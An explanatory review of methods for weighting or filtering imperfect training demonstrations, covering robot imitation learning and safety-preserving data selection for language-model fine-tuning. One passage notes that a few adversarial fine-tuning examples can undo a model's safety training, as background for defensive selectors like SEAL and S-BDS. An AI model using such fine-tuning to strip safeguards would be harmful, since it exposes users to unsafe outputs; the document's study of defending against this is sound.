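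In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They learned a score for each action from comparisons of 64-step segments, then weighted the training data with PAIL's exponential formula, either by segment or by single step. The average success rates on ten simulated robot arm tasks were as follows.

| Comparisons | Weight per segment | Weight per step | Unweighted cloning |
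|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51–52% | 40–44% | 46% |
| 500 | 78% | 63–67% | 57% |

With 50 comparisons, weighting single steps was worse than not weighting. The ranges cover two network designs, so the choice of network doesn't explain the difference. Taranovic and colleagues also used the same trained scoring model to weight progressively shorter pieces, and success fell steadily from 78% at 64 steps to 64% at 8 steps.

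Coarse weights suited their data because each segment came from a single policy and was fairly even in quality. They acknowledge that finer weights would suit segments that mix good and bad actions. Instead of guessing the temperature, as in PAIL, they set it by choosing a target for the effective number of examples, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight. By this measure, the three runs in the earlier table count as 1.7 runs at β = 10 and 2.6 at β = 50. The target can also be set as a share of the data. A share of 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but the best share was much larger with 50.

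### Extra information about the parts

If comparisons of whole runs can't locate the mistakes, the information has to come from another source. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a single expert demonstration. For each step of a compared segment, its method, search-based preference weighting, finds the closest expert step and measures the distance d between the two. The step's weight is exp(−d/τ), where τ is another temperature, and the weights in each segment are rescaled to add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry model then compares weighted sums of rewards. If a three-step segment has distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 2, then at τ = 0.7 the first two steps each get 48% of the weight and the third gets 3%.

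On eight simulated robot arm tasks with 100 comparisons, PAIL succeeded 62% of the time on average, against 45% for the same method without weights. With 200 comparisons, the rates were 69% and 42%. The weights helped most on closing a box, where they raised the success rate from 2% to 47% with 100 comparisons. When people instead of a program answered 200 comparisons, PAIL succeeded 56% of the time on that task and 70% on another, while the better of two other methods succeeded 19% and 40% of the time.

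Oddly, the steps that look most like the expert's receive most of the penalty in a rejected segment, because the weights add up to 1 there too. The results suggest that the preferred segments more than make up for this. Gao and colleagues still optimize the learned reward, though on a fixed dataset, so their method assigns credit better but lacks PAIL's protection against a wrong reward.

Another option is to compare moments within one run. People operating a robot often fumble a grasp and try again, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these retries. An annotator marks only where each correction starts. A model then learns to assign that moment a lower value than the moments shortly before and after it, using the same kind of loss as a comparison between runs. For frames away from the marks, the model learns to predict progress through the task. Each stretch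 of a demonstration gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much the predicted value rises during it.

For each of four tasks on a real robot arm, Qin and colleagues used 30 annotated runs to weight up to 200 demonstrations. The resulting policies succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 41% for unweighted cloning and 63% for weights from a model of progress alone. Stretches that a person had marked as bad got an average weight of 0.11, against 0.54 under the progress model. There were only 20 trials per task, but the new weights did best on all four. The weights help only with mistakes that the operator noticed and corrected, and the method assumes that the correction worked.

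*Good in Bad (GiB)* treats agreement among the demonstrators as the sign of quality, so it needs no judge. It first separates whole runs into consistent and inconsistent ones, then splits every run into subtasks, such as picking up an object or closing a drawer. For each subtask, it models the range of situations in the consistent runs and discards the attempts that lie furthest outside it. The robot can therefore still learn to close the drawer from a run with a clumsy grasp.

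On a real robot arm with 40 good and 20 deliberately flawed demonstrations, policies trained on the filtered data completed the whole task 70% of the time. Discarding whole demonstrations instead gave 45%, and using all the data gave 15%. However, training on only the 40 good demonstrations also gave 15%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results and suggests that the outcome varied a lot between training runs. In simulation the average gain was smaller, from 65% with all the data to 73% with the filtered data, and removing the known bad demonstrations was enough to reach 71%.

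GiB also assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. When most demonstrators make the same mistake, like the six drivers who roll through stop signs, it would discard the careful driving. A judge's comparison could correct this.

If a sensor can detect mistakes as they happen, there is no need to infer them. *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) records a penalty at each point of a demonstration, for example when a car leaves the track. It fits one statistical model to position, progress along the route and local quality. To generate a motion, it calculates the position associated with high quality at each stage, so the motion follows whichever demonstration was best there. Where every demonstration was poor, it draws a straight line between the good stretches on either side, and the robot slows down and signals the user to correct it.

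In a driving simulation, all 15 human demonstrations left the track, yet LOPAL's motions collected significantly fewer penalties than those of a model that ignored demonstration quality. On a real robot tracing a pipe with a probe, LOPAL performed up to 27% better than that model. Most of the gain came from deleting the penalized points, since a version that did only that performed about as well once there were several demonstrations, and joining up the good stretches helped mainly when there were only one or two. Both tasks involved following a fixed path, which makes it easy to match the same stage across demonstrations. Heidersberger and colleagues leave larger problems, such as coordinating two arms, to future work.

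## Robot demonstrations recorded by people: quality labels and trial runs

In most of the experiments so far, the demonstrators were policies saved partway through training, and a program compared their trajectories using the true return. On real robots, people usually record the demonstrations by steering the arm, and it is harder to tell which recordings are good. One operator may fumble a grasp and recover, while another uses a grip that slips when the robot copies it. Most of these recordings end in success, so success doesn't help to sort them.

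Much of the research uses RoboMimic, a public benchmark of simulated robot arm tasks demonstrated by human operators. Its square-nut task, where the arm puts a nut on a rod, has 300 demonstrations from six operators. Two operators are labelled good, two okay and two bad.

### Coarse labels and unfamiliar operators

Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, trained a model on 150 of these demonstrations and their labels, then tested whether it could pick out the good ones among the other 150. They object that CAIL needs a full ranking of its labelled runs, which takes more work than assigning three coarse labels. With 50 runs per label, the labels still provide 7,500 pairs in which one run is better than the other.

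Their method, L2D, has four steps.

1. Cut each labelled demonstration into segments of 48 steps, and add to each state its position in the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
2. Train a network to convert each segment into a short list of numbers, so that segments with the same label end up close together and segments with different labels end up far apart. Treat the closing segments of all runs as alike, because every run ends with the nut going on the rod.
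3. Train a second network to score the converted segments, using a pairwise ranking loss on segments with different labels.
4. Learn the typical range of scores for each label, assign every segment of a new run to the likeliest label, and rank the new runs by their share of good segments.

Position in the run matters because hovering over the nut is normal early on but a sign of trouble near the end. Kuhar and colleagues measured how far apart the scores of good, okay and bad runs were. The total distance was 0.42 for preference learning alone, 0.96 with the first network's grouping by label, 1.77 with the positions added, and 1.87 with the rule about closing segments.

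In the harder of the two main tests, the new demonstrations came from operators who were not in the model's training data. Each method picked 50 of the 150 runs, and a policy was trained on only those 50.

| Selection method | Good runs among the 50 | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 20% |
| Grouping by label, without preference learning | 23 | 36% |
| Similarity to an expert policy | 23 | 38% |
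| Preference learning alone, adapted from T-REX | 27 | 38% |
| L2D | 39 | 44% |
| Perfect selection | 50 | 46% |

With familiar operators, L2D picked 43 good runs out of 50. A policy trained on these and the 50 best labelled runs succeeded 66% of the time. Perfect selection gave the same success rate, and random selection gave 44%.

In the test with new operators, the 150 labels amounted to a ranking of three people. Each demonstration took its operator's label, and the split put different people in each half, so the labelled half had one good, one okay and one bad operator. The model had to work out which differences between the three reflected skill and which were personal style. It largely succeeded, though the new half also had only three people.

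Kuhar and colleagues compare policies trained on equal numbers of runs, so the table shows that 50 good runs beat 50 random ones. A practitioner has to choose between the 50 good runs and all 150, and the table doesn't show which is better.

The L2D researchers also collected new demonstrations from a varied group of operators. For stacking cubes with a real arm, they labelled 100 runs and selected from another 100. Of L2D's picks, 97% were high-quality, compared with 33% of random picks, and the policy trained on L2D's picks succeeded in 80% of ten trials, compared with 50% for the policy trained on random picks. For lifting a cube, only 45% of L2D's picks were high-quality, yet success rose from 30% to 53%. Because that selection was close to random, some of the rise may be chance.

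### Letting the robot's failures judge the demonstrations

People label a demonstration by how good it looks, which may differ from how well a robot can copy it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. The operator succeeds, but the spoon tends to slip when a robot tries the same grip. Their method, Demo-SCORE, looks for such demonstrations by having the robot try what it has learned.

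1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at evenly spaced points in training.
2. Run each copy several times and record whether each rollout succeeds.
3. For every copy except the last, train a small classifier on its rollouts to predict, from a single state, whether the rollout succeeded. Keep the classifier that predicts best on the last copy's rollouts.
4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, and discard the demonstration if its average is below the average for the rollouts that trained the classifier.
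5. Train a policy on the demonstrations that remain.

Using several copies protects against overfitting. Each copy fails in its own ways, and a classifier trained on only one copy's rollouts can mistake these for signs of a bad strategy. Without the check on the last copy's rollouts, average success on the square-nut task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

In simulation, Chen and colleagues mixed strategies in varying proportions. For the square-nut task, they combined one skilled person's demonstrations with demonstrations from scripted programs that gripped the nut in other ways. The main experiments used 100 rollouts from each of four copies. They report that filtering raised success by 15 to 35 percentage points across this task and a two-armed peg insertion task. On the square-nut task, they then trained each classifier on fewer rollouts, while keeping 50 from the last copy for the check.

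| Rollouts per copy | Demo-SCORE | All demonstrations plus successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.4% | 88.2% |
| 50 | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| 25 | 93.2% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 81.6% |

Training on the demonstrations alone gave 79.9%. With ten rollouts per copy, 80 in total, Demo-SCORE still gained 12 points. Adding the robot's successful runs to the data helped less because the data still included the unreliable demonstrations.

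On a real two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues used 100 to 125 rollouts per task. Filtering the demonstrations raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points, and by almost 30 on average, on four tasks with 40 to 120 demonstrations each. In the strawberry-picking task, the classifier mostly discarded demonstrations that approached from above, a fault an annotator could easily overlook. The original policy never completed a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, so the team scored its rollouts by the share of five subtasks completed. The policy trained on the filtered demonstrations completed the full task 20% of the time.

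Demo-SCORE suits these mixtures because each strategy passes through different states. Skilled and clumsy operators, however, may pass through much the same states. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested their own version of Demo-SCORE and found it relatively ineffective on RoboMimic demonstrations of mixed quality, where successful and failed rollouts looked alike.

### Tracing an outcome back to the demonstrations

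CUPID also scores demonstrations by rollout outcomes, but it estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's actions. It uses influence functions, which predict, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

For a demonstration ξ, Agia and colleagues define the influence on performance as

influence(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ).

Here J is the policy's expected return, ℓ(ξ) is the cloning loss on the demonstration, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cloning loss over the whole dataset. −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ) is the direction in which the trained policy would move if ξ had more weight, and its product with ∇J is the resulting change in return. This product is the exact hypergradient for a data weight, with the return in place of the outer loss.

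Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because the return depends on the physics of the task. The standard solution in reinforcement learning, known as REINFORCE, is to estimate it from rollouts:

∇J = average over rollouts of [return × sum over steps of ∇log π(a′|s′)],

where a′ is the action that the robot took in state s′. The physics drops out because changing the policy changes only the probabilities of its actions. Substituting this into the definition gives a procedure.

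1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it m times, and give each rollout a return of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For each step of a rollout and each step of a demonstration, calculate how much more probable the rollout's action would become if the demonstration step counted slightly more. This is the action influence.
4. Add up the action influences between the demonstration and the rollout, divide by the rollout's length, and multiply by its return.
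5. Average the results over all the rollouts. Then remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages, or add new ones with the highest, and retrain.

Suppose a demonstration's summed influence is 0.3 on each of two successful rollouts and 0.8 on a failed one. Its score is (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.8)/3, or about −0.07, so it is a candidate for removal even though its influence on both successful rollouts was positive.

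The policies in these experiments have too many parameters for H⁻¹ to be computed exactly, so Agia and colleagues compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers and approximate the matrix. They also use a substitute for the log-probability, which isn't directly available from their diffusion policies. These policies generate an action by removing noise from a random one. Scoring a full dataset still takes about as much computation as training the policy.

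### Why a few rollouts give a noisy score

CUPID records each rollout as a success or a failure and multiplies a demonstration's influence on every action in the rollout by that single result. If the robot grasps an object perfectly and then drops it, the demonstrations that taught the grasp get lower scores too. With enough rollouts, good grasps also appear in successful ones, which raises those scores again, but when there are only a few, the scores depend heavily on which rollouts happened to fail.

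As a rough example, suppose a demonstration teaches a grip that the robot uses in 20% of its rollouts and that succeeds 60% of the time. If the demonstration affects only these rollouts, and all of them equally, its score is positive when most of them succeed and negative when most fail. In 25 rollouts, the robot uses the grip about five times, and there is a 32% chance that the score is negative. In 100 rollouts, with about 20 uses, the chance falls to 13%.

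Agia and colleagues point out that curation needs only the order of the demonstrations, so the scores don't have to be precise. In their tests, the order settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two RoboMimic tasks, lifting a cube and placing a square nut, and after 50 to 100 on Transport, a harder two-armed task. They used 100 rollouts in simulation and 25 on a real robot. They also averaged the score with a measure that penalizes demonstrations with erratic influence. This combination gave the highest success rates on the RoboMimic data and beat selection by the benchmark's own quality labels in three of five cases.

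In two of the real-robot tasks, CUPID found problems that a person ranking the demonstrations would probably miss. In one, the robot had to get a box under a shelf. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 slid the box and 40 picked it up and moved it first. The team then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. Demo-SCORE had no successes to learn from, but CUPID could give low scores to the demonstrations that had encouraged the failed actions. The retrained policy switched largely to picking up the box and succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. This worked because the demonstrations already included a method that suited the new weight distribution.

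In the other task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. It could pull horizontally unless another book lay on top, in which case it had to pull vertically. Most demonstrations with a white background showed horizontal pulls, so the policy learned to associate that background with horizontal pulls and often knocked the upper book off. It succeeded 44% of the time. Demo-SCORE's classifier apparently treated the upper book as the cause of failure, since it was present in the failed runs. CUPID identified the horizontal pulls against a white background as the cause, and success rose to 84%. Each success rate comes from only 25 trials.

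Larger models can also benefit from data selected using a small policy. Agia and colleagues found that such data improved π0, a general robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction, when they fine-tuned it on the same task. *ATHENA* (2026) applies the rollout-based estimate directly to π0.

### A few good demonstrations as the standard

Rollouts occupy the robot and require someone to reset the scene. Lee and colleagues' method, Quality over Quantity (QoQ), avoids them by using a validation set of 10 to 20 successful demonstrations. It estimates how much each training example would help the policy imitate that set. For each state-action pair, QoQ takes the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded action, scales it to length 1, and computes its dot product with the corresponding gradient for every validation pair. The pair's score is the largest of these products,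 and a demonstration's score is the average over its pairs. QoQ omits the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, to save computation.

Scoring a training step by its largest product instead of its average helps when the step is relevant to only a short part of the task. Suppose 10% of the validation steps are grasps and the rest involve carrying the object. A good training example of a grasp might have a product of 0.9 with the grasping steps and −0.1 with the others. Its average is 0, the same as for an irrelevant step, but its maximum is 0.9. However, a step can also score highly by matching one validation step, even if it conflicts badly with the rest.

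In a simulated task of moving a can, half of the 200 training runs were failures. With ten successful runs as the standard, 99.4% of the data that QoQ kept came from successful runs, compared with 67.8% for the best rival. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival policy. On a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% for QoQ and 56.7% for the best rival. In both tests, the number of runs to keep was set to the true number of successes. The tests mostly measured whether QoQ could detect failures, and a success label on each run would have identified those perfectly.

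In a third test, QoQ's scores would be harder to replace with quality labels. The training data were 80 runs of moving a peach, a mango, a snack or a packet of gum, and the validation set was ten runs of moving a banana. A policy trained on the half of the runs that QoQ scored highest succeeded 93.3% of the time. QoQ can also score a run using rollouts, by subtracting the run's similarity to failed rollouts from its similarity to successful ones. For opening a cabinet, 20 rollouts (five successes and 15 failures) were enough for a policy trained on the filtered data to outperform one trained on the full dataset.

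Other researchers found QoQ less useful. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a few demonstrations of each target task and searched thousands from other tasks for useful additions. In three of their five settings, data selected by QoQ gave success rates 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than a random selection. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, which suggests that QoQ did no better than random selection in those settings.

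Jeong and colleagues propose PICKER, which needs less computation and doesn't train on the candidates before scoring them. It runs the pretrained policy on a recorded state and computes the direction in which the policy's action differs from the recorded action. A candidate scores highly if the policy makes similar errors on it and on the target demonstrations in similar situations. In one setting, PICKER took about 2 minutes per task to choose the data, compared with 13 minutes for QoQ, and the resulting policy succeeded 35.3% of the time, compared with 30.9% for random selection. PICKER had the highest success rate in four of the five settings.

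### Scoring without a judge

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use neither labels nor rollouts. Their method, DemInf, measures the mutual information between states and actions, or how much knowing the state tells you about the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(A) is the entropy of the actions overall, and H(A|S) is their entropy once the state is known. If an operator always moves left in one state and right in another, and both states are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit. An operator who picks a direction at random in each state scores 0, and so does one who always moves left. A high score requires varied actions that depend consistently on the state, and such actions are also easier for a policy to copy.

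The mutual information between states and actions is difficult to estimate from a few hundred runs. Hejna and colleagues compress the states and actions into short lists of numbers and find the nearest neighbours of each state-action pair. They then count how many other pairs are at least as close in state alone, and how many in action alone. A pair scores lower when many other pairs have similar states but different actions, which happens when operators act differently in the same situation. A run's score is the average over its pairs.

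On images from RoboMimic's can-moving task, filtering with DemInf raised success by more than 10 points over training on all the data. On the square-nut task, DemInf was the only method tested that did better than training on all the data.

But predictable actions can also be wrong. Hejna and colleagues warn that a robot that pauses for a long time scores well, since its action during the pause is easy to predict. Like GiB, DemInf would probably favour the six drivers who roll through the stop signs, since they are the majority. Similarly, in the task with the box under the shelf, Agia and colleagues found that DemInf treated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as low quality, and the policy kept sliding the box.

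### What the signals cost and what they miss

| Method | Signal and amount used | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2D | Coarse labels on 60 to 150 runs | A person's time to watch and label the runs | Techniques that look good but that the robot can't copy |
| Demo-SCORE | Outcomes of 80 to 400 rollouts | Robot time, and checking each outcome | Causes of failure that don't show up as distinctive states |
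| CUPID | Outcomes of 100 simulated or 25 real rollouts | Robot time, plus about as much computation as training | Effects of combinations of demonstrations |
| QoQ | 10 to 20 good demonstrations | Finding or recording them, and training a policy first | Good techniques that the examples don't contain |
| DemInf | None | Computation only | Whether the consistent behaviour is the right one |

A rollout outcome carries about as much information as one comparison, but it concerns the learner's own behaviour. Rollouts can show that the robot drops spoons that people hold securely, which a ranking of demonstrations can't. However, someone first has to train a policy that is good enough to be informative. If the policy fails in the same way every time, Demo-SCORE has nothing to learn from, and CUPID can only steer the policy away from what it tried.

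Demo-SCORE's threshold determines how many demonstrations to discard, which was between 16% and 67% in the square-nut mixtures. CUPID and QoQ require the user to choose this number. Agia and colleagues leave how to choose it as an open problem, and Lee and colleagues recommend trying several sizes, which means training and testing a policy for each.

### When filtering does harm

Discarding a demonstration removes its mistakes, but also any situations that only it covers. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made their policies worse on the square-nut task, while about 15% of the data was enough for the cube-lifting task. When they filtered by RoboMimic's quality labels, the average quality of the remaining data rose steadily, but success fell on two of the three tasks.

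This seems to contradict the gains that Hejna and colleagues report on the square-nut task, but the difference may come from the policies. Hejna and colleagues trained a simple network on camera images, while Agia and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which can represent several ways of doing a task without averaging them. A policy that can keep good and bad behaviour apart is harmed less by bad demonstrations and still learns from the extra situations they cover. If that is right, a filter that helps one policy could harm another trained on the same demonstrations.

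Hejna and colleagues also found that filtering did not beat using all the data when they trained a real robot to put a pen in a cup. Half of the 60 demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. Training on the half that DemInf preferred worked much better than training on a random half, but slightly worse than training on all 60. They suggest that the task was hard enough that even poor demonstrations helped the policy learn to interpret its camera images. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can reduce the range of states a policy can handle. They recommend using it in the final stage of training on a specific task, after the policy has learned from broader data.

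Keeping every demonstration can also hurt performance. In one experiment by Jeong and colleagues, adding all the demonstrations from other tasks lowered the success rate from 16.9% to 12.1%, and adding a random selection gave 12.6%.

More detailed filtering doesn't necessarily help. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested a separate quality measure for each phase of three tasks involving contact between objects. With five training runs per condition, this strategy was never the best of the three compared and was the worst on two tasks. The paper attributes the result to a diluted signal and recommends finding one measure that detects the defect. That may be difficult, since *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that scores based on actions alone miss the structural defects that make policies worse. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026)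 notes that researchers rarely measure the gap between detecting bad demonstrations and improving the policy.

Some good demonstrations are recorded with the wrong written instruction, such as a robot picking up a bottle under the instruction to place it in a box. Someone judging only the quality of the movement would not notice the error. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) studies such recordings. Its method compares each recording with others that look similar, checks whether the instruction fits, and suggests a replacement.

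They gave 30% of the instructions in a real-robot dataset of 1,260 demonstrations the wrong text, then trained policies on the data.

| Treatment of suspect demonstrations | Average success | Success at placing objects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them unchanged | 73.8% | 50% |
| Remove them | 78.8% | 40% |
| Correct the instruction | 90.0% | 65% |

Removing the suspect runs helped on average but may have hurt placement, which requires precise control and therefore many examples. Placement success fell from 50% to 40%, but with 20 trials each, that is a difference of two trials. Correcting the instructions worked best overall because it removed the error and kept the movements.

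## Language models: a small trusted set that selects training data

The demonstrations for a language model are written answers. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on thousands of questions and answers, and the model learns to answer in the same way, even when the answers are careless or harmful. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's earlier safety training. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that a few adversarial examples are enough to undo it, and that even harmless data can weaken it. The paper's method is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and for datasets too large to check by hand.

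SEAL has the same two-level structure as CAIL, but its outer loss measures the model's performance on a trusted set of good answers instead of on comparisons. Ren and colleagues similarly used a trusted set of correctly labelled images.

### One number per answer

SEAL gives each training example i a number ω_i, which determines its weight:

σ_i = exp(ω_i) / (exp(ω_1) + exp(ω_2) + … + exp(ω_N)).

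The weights add up to 1, so an example can gain weight only if others lose it, and the learner can't bring the inner loss to zero by setting every weight to zero. The goal is to find weights for which a model fine-tuned on the weighted data assigns high probability to the trusted answers.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues avoid a full training run for every change of the weights. They replace the nested problem with a penalty, which also needs no second derivatives. For any model, the gap is its weighted loss on the fine-tuning data minus the lowest weighted loss that any model could reach, so it is zero only for a model that solves the inner problem. Training then minimizes a single sum over the model and the weights together:

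(1 − γ) × (loss on the trusted answers) + γ × gap.

A larger γ keeps the model closer to the inner solution. The full algorithm uses two copies of the model.

1. Train the main copy on a trusted answer and a weighted fine-tuning example.
2. Train the second copy on the weighted example only.
3. Lower the example's weight if its loss is higher under the main copy than under the second, and raise it if the loss is lower.

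If an answer has a loss of 2.5 under the main copy and 1.5 under the second, training on the trusted answers has made that answer harder to fit, so it probably conflicts with them.

To save memory, the main experiments drop the second copy and assume that it would fit every example perfectly, so the gap is the main copy's loss. In this simplified version, a difficult but harmless answer with a loss of 2.5 under both copies loses weight to easier answers, although it would keep its weight in the full method. In these runs γ also stayed below 0.1, so the main copy trained almost entirely on trusted answers. The selector therefore ranks the data roughly by how probable they are under a model trained on the trusted set.

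### What SEAL did to safety and usefulness

The main test mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions and their answers with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. The trusted set was another 112,000 examples from the same source as the ordinary instructions, so it was as large as the mixture it helped to select from.

Shen and colleagues kept the 80% of examples with the highest weights and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. GPT-4 then compared this model's answers with those of one fine-tuned on all the data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the selected examples, so 50% means no difference.

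| Training data | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
| Everything, plus 2–3% safety examples | 58.0% | 54.2% | 64.5% |
| SEAL's 80% | 60.2% | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| SEAL's 80%, plus 3% safety examples | 67.2% | 53.9% | 77.3% |

SEAL made the model safer without making it less useful. But adding a few thousand safety examples to the training data, which needs no selector, gave three-quarters of SEAL's gain on harmful requests. On a second model, Merlinite-7B, the added examples did slightly better than SEAL on harmful requests (62.9% against 61.5%), though SEAL was well ahead on dialogue.

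These win rates don't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer. In the paper's example comparison, both models refuse to help hack a company's database, but the losing answer mentions that online tutorials exist.

Keeping 80% of the data also suited this mixture, in which 80% of the examples were ordinary. With only 20% kept for Merlinite, SEAL raised the average safety win rate by about 14 points and random selection raised it by 15. Training on less data does less damage to safety, whichever examples remain. With 80% kept, SEAL gained 16 to 19 points and random selection gained 5. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, about as long as fine-tuning on all the data, but a selector trained with a smaller model also worked for the larger one.

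### Keeping the question and replacing the answer

SEAL weights a question and its answer together, so it discards a useful question if the answer is harmful. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, have the current model write new answers to some of the questions and weight each new answer separately. If a question has several new answers, the weight of answer g is

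exp(−loss of g) / (sum of exp(−loss) over all the answers to that question).

Two answers with losses of 20 and 21 get 73% and 27% of the weight. The formula needs no further optimization, so the weights can be updated as the answers change. Because the model also trains on the trusted set, the answers it finds probable should be more likely to resemble the trusted ones. The loss adds up over the words of an answer, so the formula also favours short answers.

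In the tests on Llama-3-8B, five new answers per question were only slightly better than one and took 30.5 hours instead of 13.8, so Xiao and colleagues recommend one. A single answer has no others to share the weight with, so most of the gain must come from the rewriting.

The best version rewrote answers to the 10% of questions that the selector ranked lowest. On a mixture like SEAL's, the loss on the trusted answers fell from 0.85 with selection alone to 0.82. In another run, the trusted set came from pairs of replies in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. The loss fell from 0.53 to 0.43, while mixing the trusted data into the training gave 0.58. These losses, and the accuracy on general question-answering tests that the paper also reports, don't measure how the model responds to harmful requests.

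The paper also proves that the best possible selection puts all the weight on useful examples, meaning those that some model can fit perfectly while also being optimal on the trusted set. Mixing without selection always leaves some weight on the others. The proof assumes that a single model could fit every training example perfectly. This assumption fails when the model writes several different answers to the same question, because no model can give each of them a probability of 1. The theorem also allows all the weight to go on one useful example.

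### When a few examples take most of the weight

In practice, the weights are concentrated in a small share of the examples. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, trained SEAL's selector on its own mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions, using the newer Llama 3.1. The top 5% of examples held 42% of the total weight, and the top 20% held 64%.

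The memory-saving shortcut helps explain this. For a fixed model, the weighted loss is a weighted average, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the example with the smallest loss. This causes trouble when SEAL keeps the top 80%, because the cut-off falls among examples whose weights are close to zero. Shi and colleagues argue that the order of those examples is unreliable.

Their method, S-BDS, adds a term to the outer objective that penalizes concentration:

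λ × (p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_N log p_N),

where p_i is example i's share of the weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, R, is the negative of the entropy that PAIL uses, so lowering it evens out the shares. Its gradient with respect to ω_i is p_i(log p_i − R). If four examples have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the gradient is 0.41 for the first and −0.14 for each of the others, so a step downhill takes weight from the first and gives it to the rest. For a fixed model, the best shares are proportional to exp(−γ × loss/λ), which is PAIL's formula with the loss of an answer in place of the score of a run.

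With λ = 1, the share of the top 5% fell from 42% to 13%. The effective number of examples, by the measure used in PAWS, rose from 21% to 78% of the total.

Shi and colleagues developed S-BDS for models that answer patients' questions. They drew on 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the doctors' answers as relatively safe. In one exchange, a patient with a swollen neck after a root canal asked whether to go ahead with a flight and a diving trip. The doctor replied that there was no need to postpone and gave doses for an antibiotic and painkillers.

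GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 answers to make them safer. Five licensed clinicians then checked 25,000 of these over three rounds, and those became the trusted set. The selection methods chose from the other 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 of the riskiest originals. Each method kept 80%, which again was the true share of better answers. The table gives each resulting model's score for medical quality and the percentage of its answers that GPT-4 judged safe.

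| Data kept | Llama 3.1: quality | Llama 3.1: safe | Qwen3: quality | Qwen3: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.1 | 57.3% | 30.8 | 79.8% |
| Random 80% | 14.6 | 62.9% | 31.2 | 81.8% |
| SEAL | 18.9 | 64.7% | 31.3 | 82.6% |
| S-BDS | 19.0 | 69.3% | 31.8 | 85.6% |

The safety test has 466 questions, so S-BDS's lead over SEAL is about 22 answers on Llama and 14 on Qwen. All runs used one random seed, and GPT-4 agreed with clinicians on 89% of a sample of the answers. The results are consistent with less concentrated weights giving a better ranking, but leads this small could also be partly luck.

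### Clean comparisons that weight noisy ones

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) has the nearest equivalent to CAIL's ranking. Both its trusted set and the data weighted using that set consist of comparisons. Each comparison is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one, and some of the labels are wrong. The paper trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer as having a high reward if the model being trained gives it a higher probability than a reference model does. It then puts the difference between the two answers' rewards, u, into the Bradley–Terry formula.

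Wrong labels shift the u that DPO learns. Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which makes the best u equal to log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins only 66% of them, and the best u falls to log(0.66/0.34), or 0.66. Weights can undo the shift. If every label in favour of A counts 4.6 times as much as a label in favour of B, the best u is 2.2 again. In general, the required ratio is

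(weight of labels for A) / (weight of labels for B) = [η/(1 − η)] / [q/(1 − q)],

where η is the true probability that judges prefer A and q is the share of noisy labels that favour A.

Nobody knows η in practice. Qu and colleagues prove that, in an ideal case, bilevel optimization still finds the right ratio when the outer loss is the DPO loss on clean comparisons. They assume unlimited data and a learner that solves the inner problem completely. They also assume that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in both the clean and the noisy data, that this chance doesn't depend on which answer is really better, and that the learner can set the weights and the value of u separately for every pair.

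Under these conditions the clean comparisons cover every pair, so training on them alone would also give the correct u. The theorem therefore shows that reweighting targets the correct u, which is how the paper presents it, but not that a few hundred clean comparisons are enough to find it.

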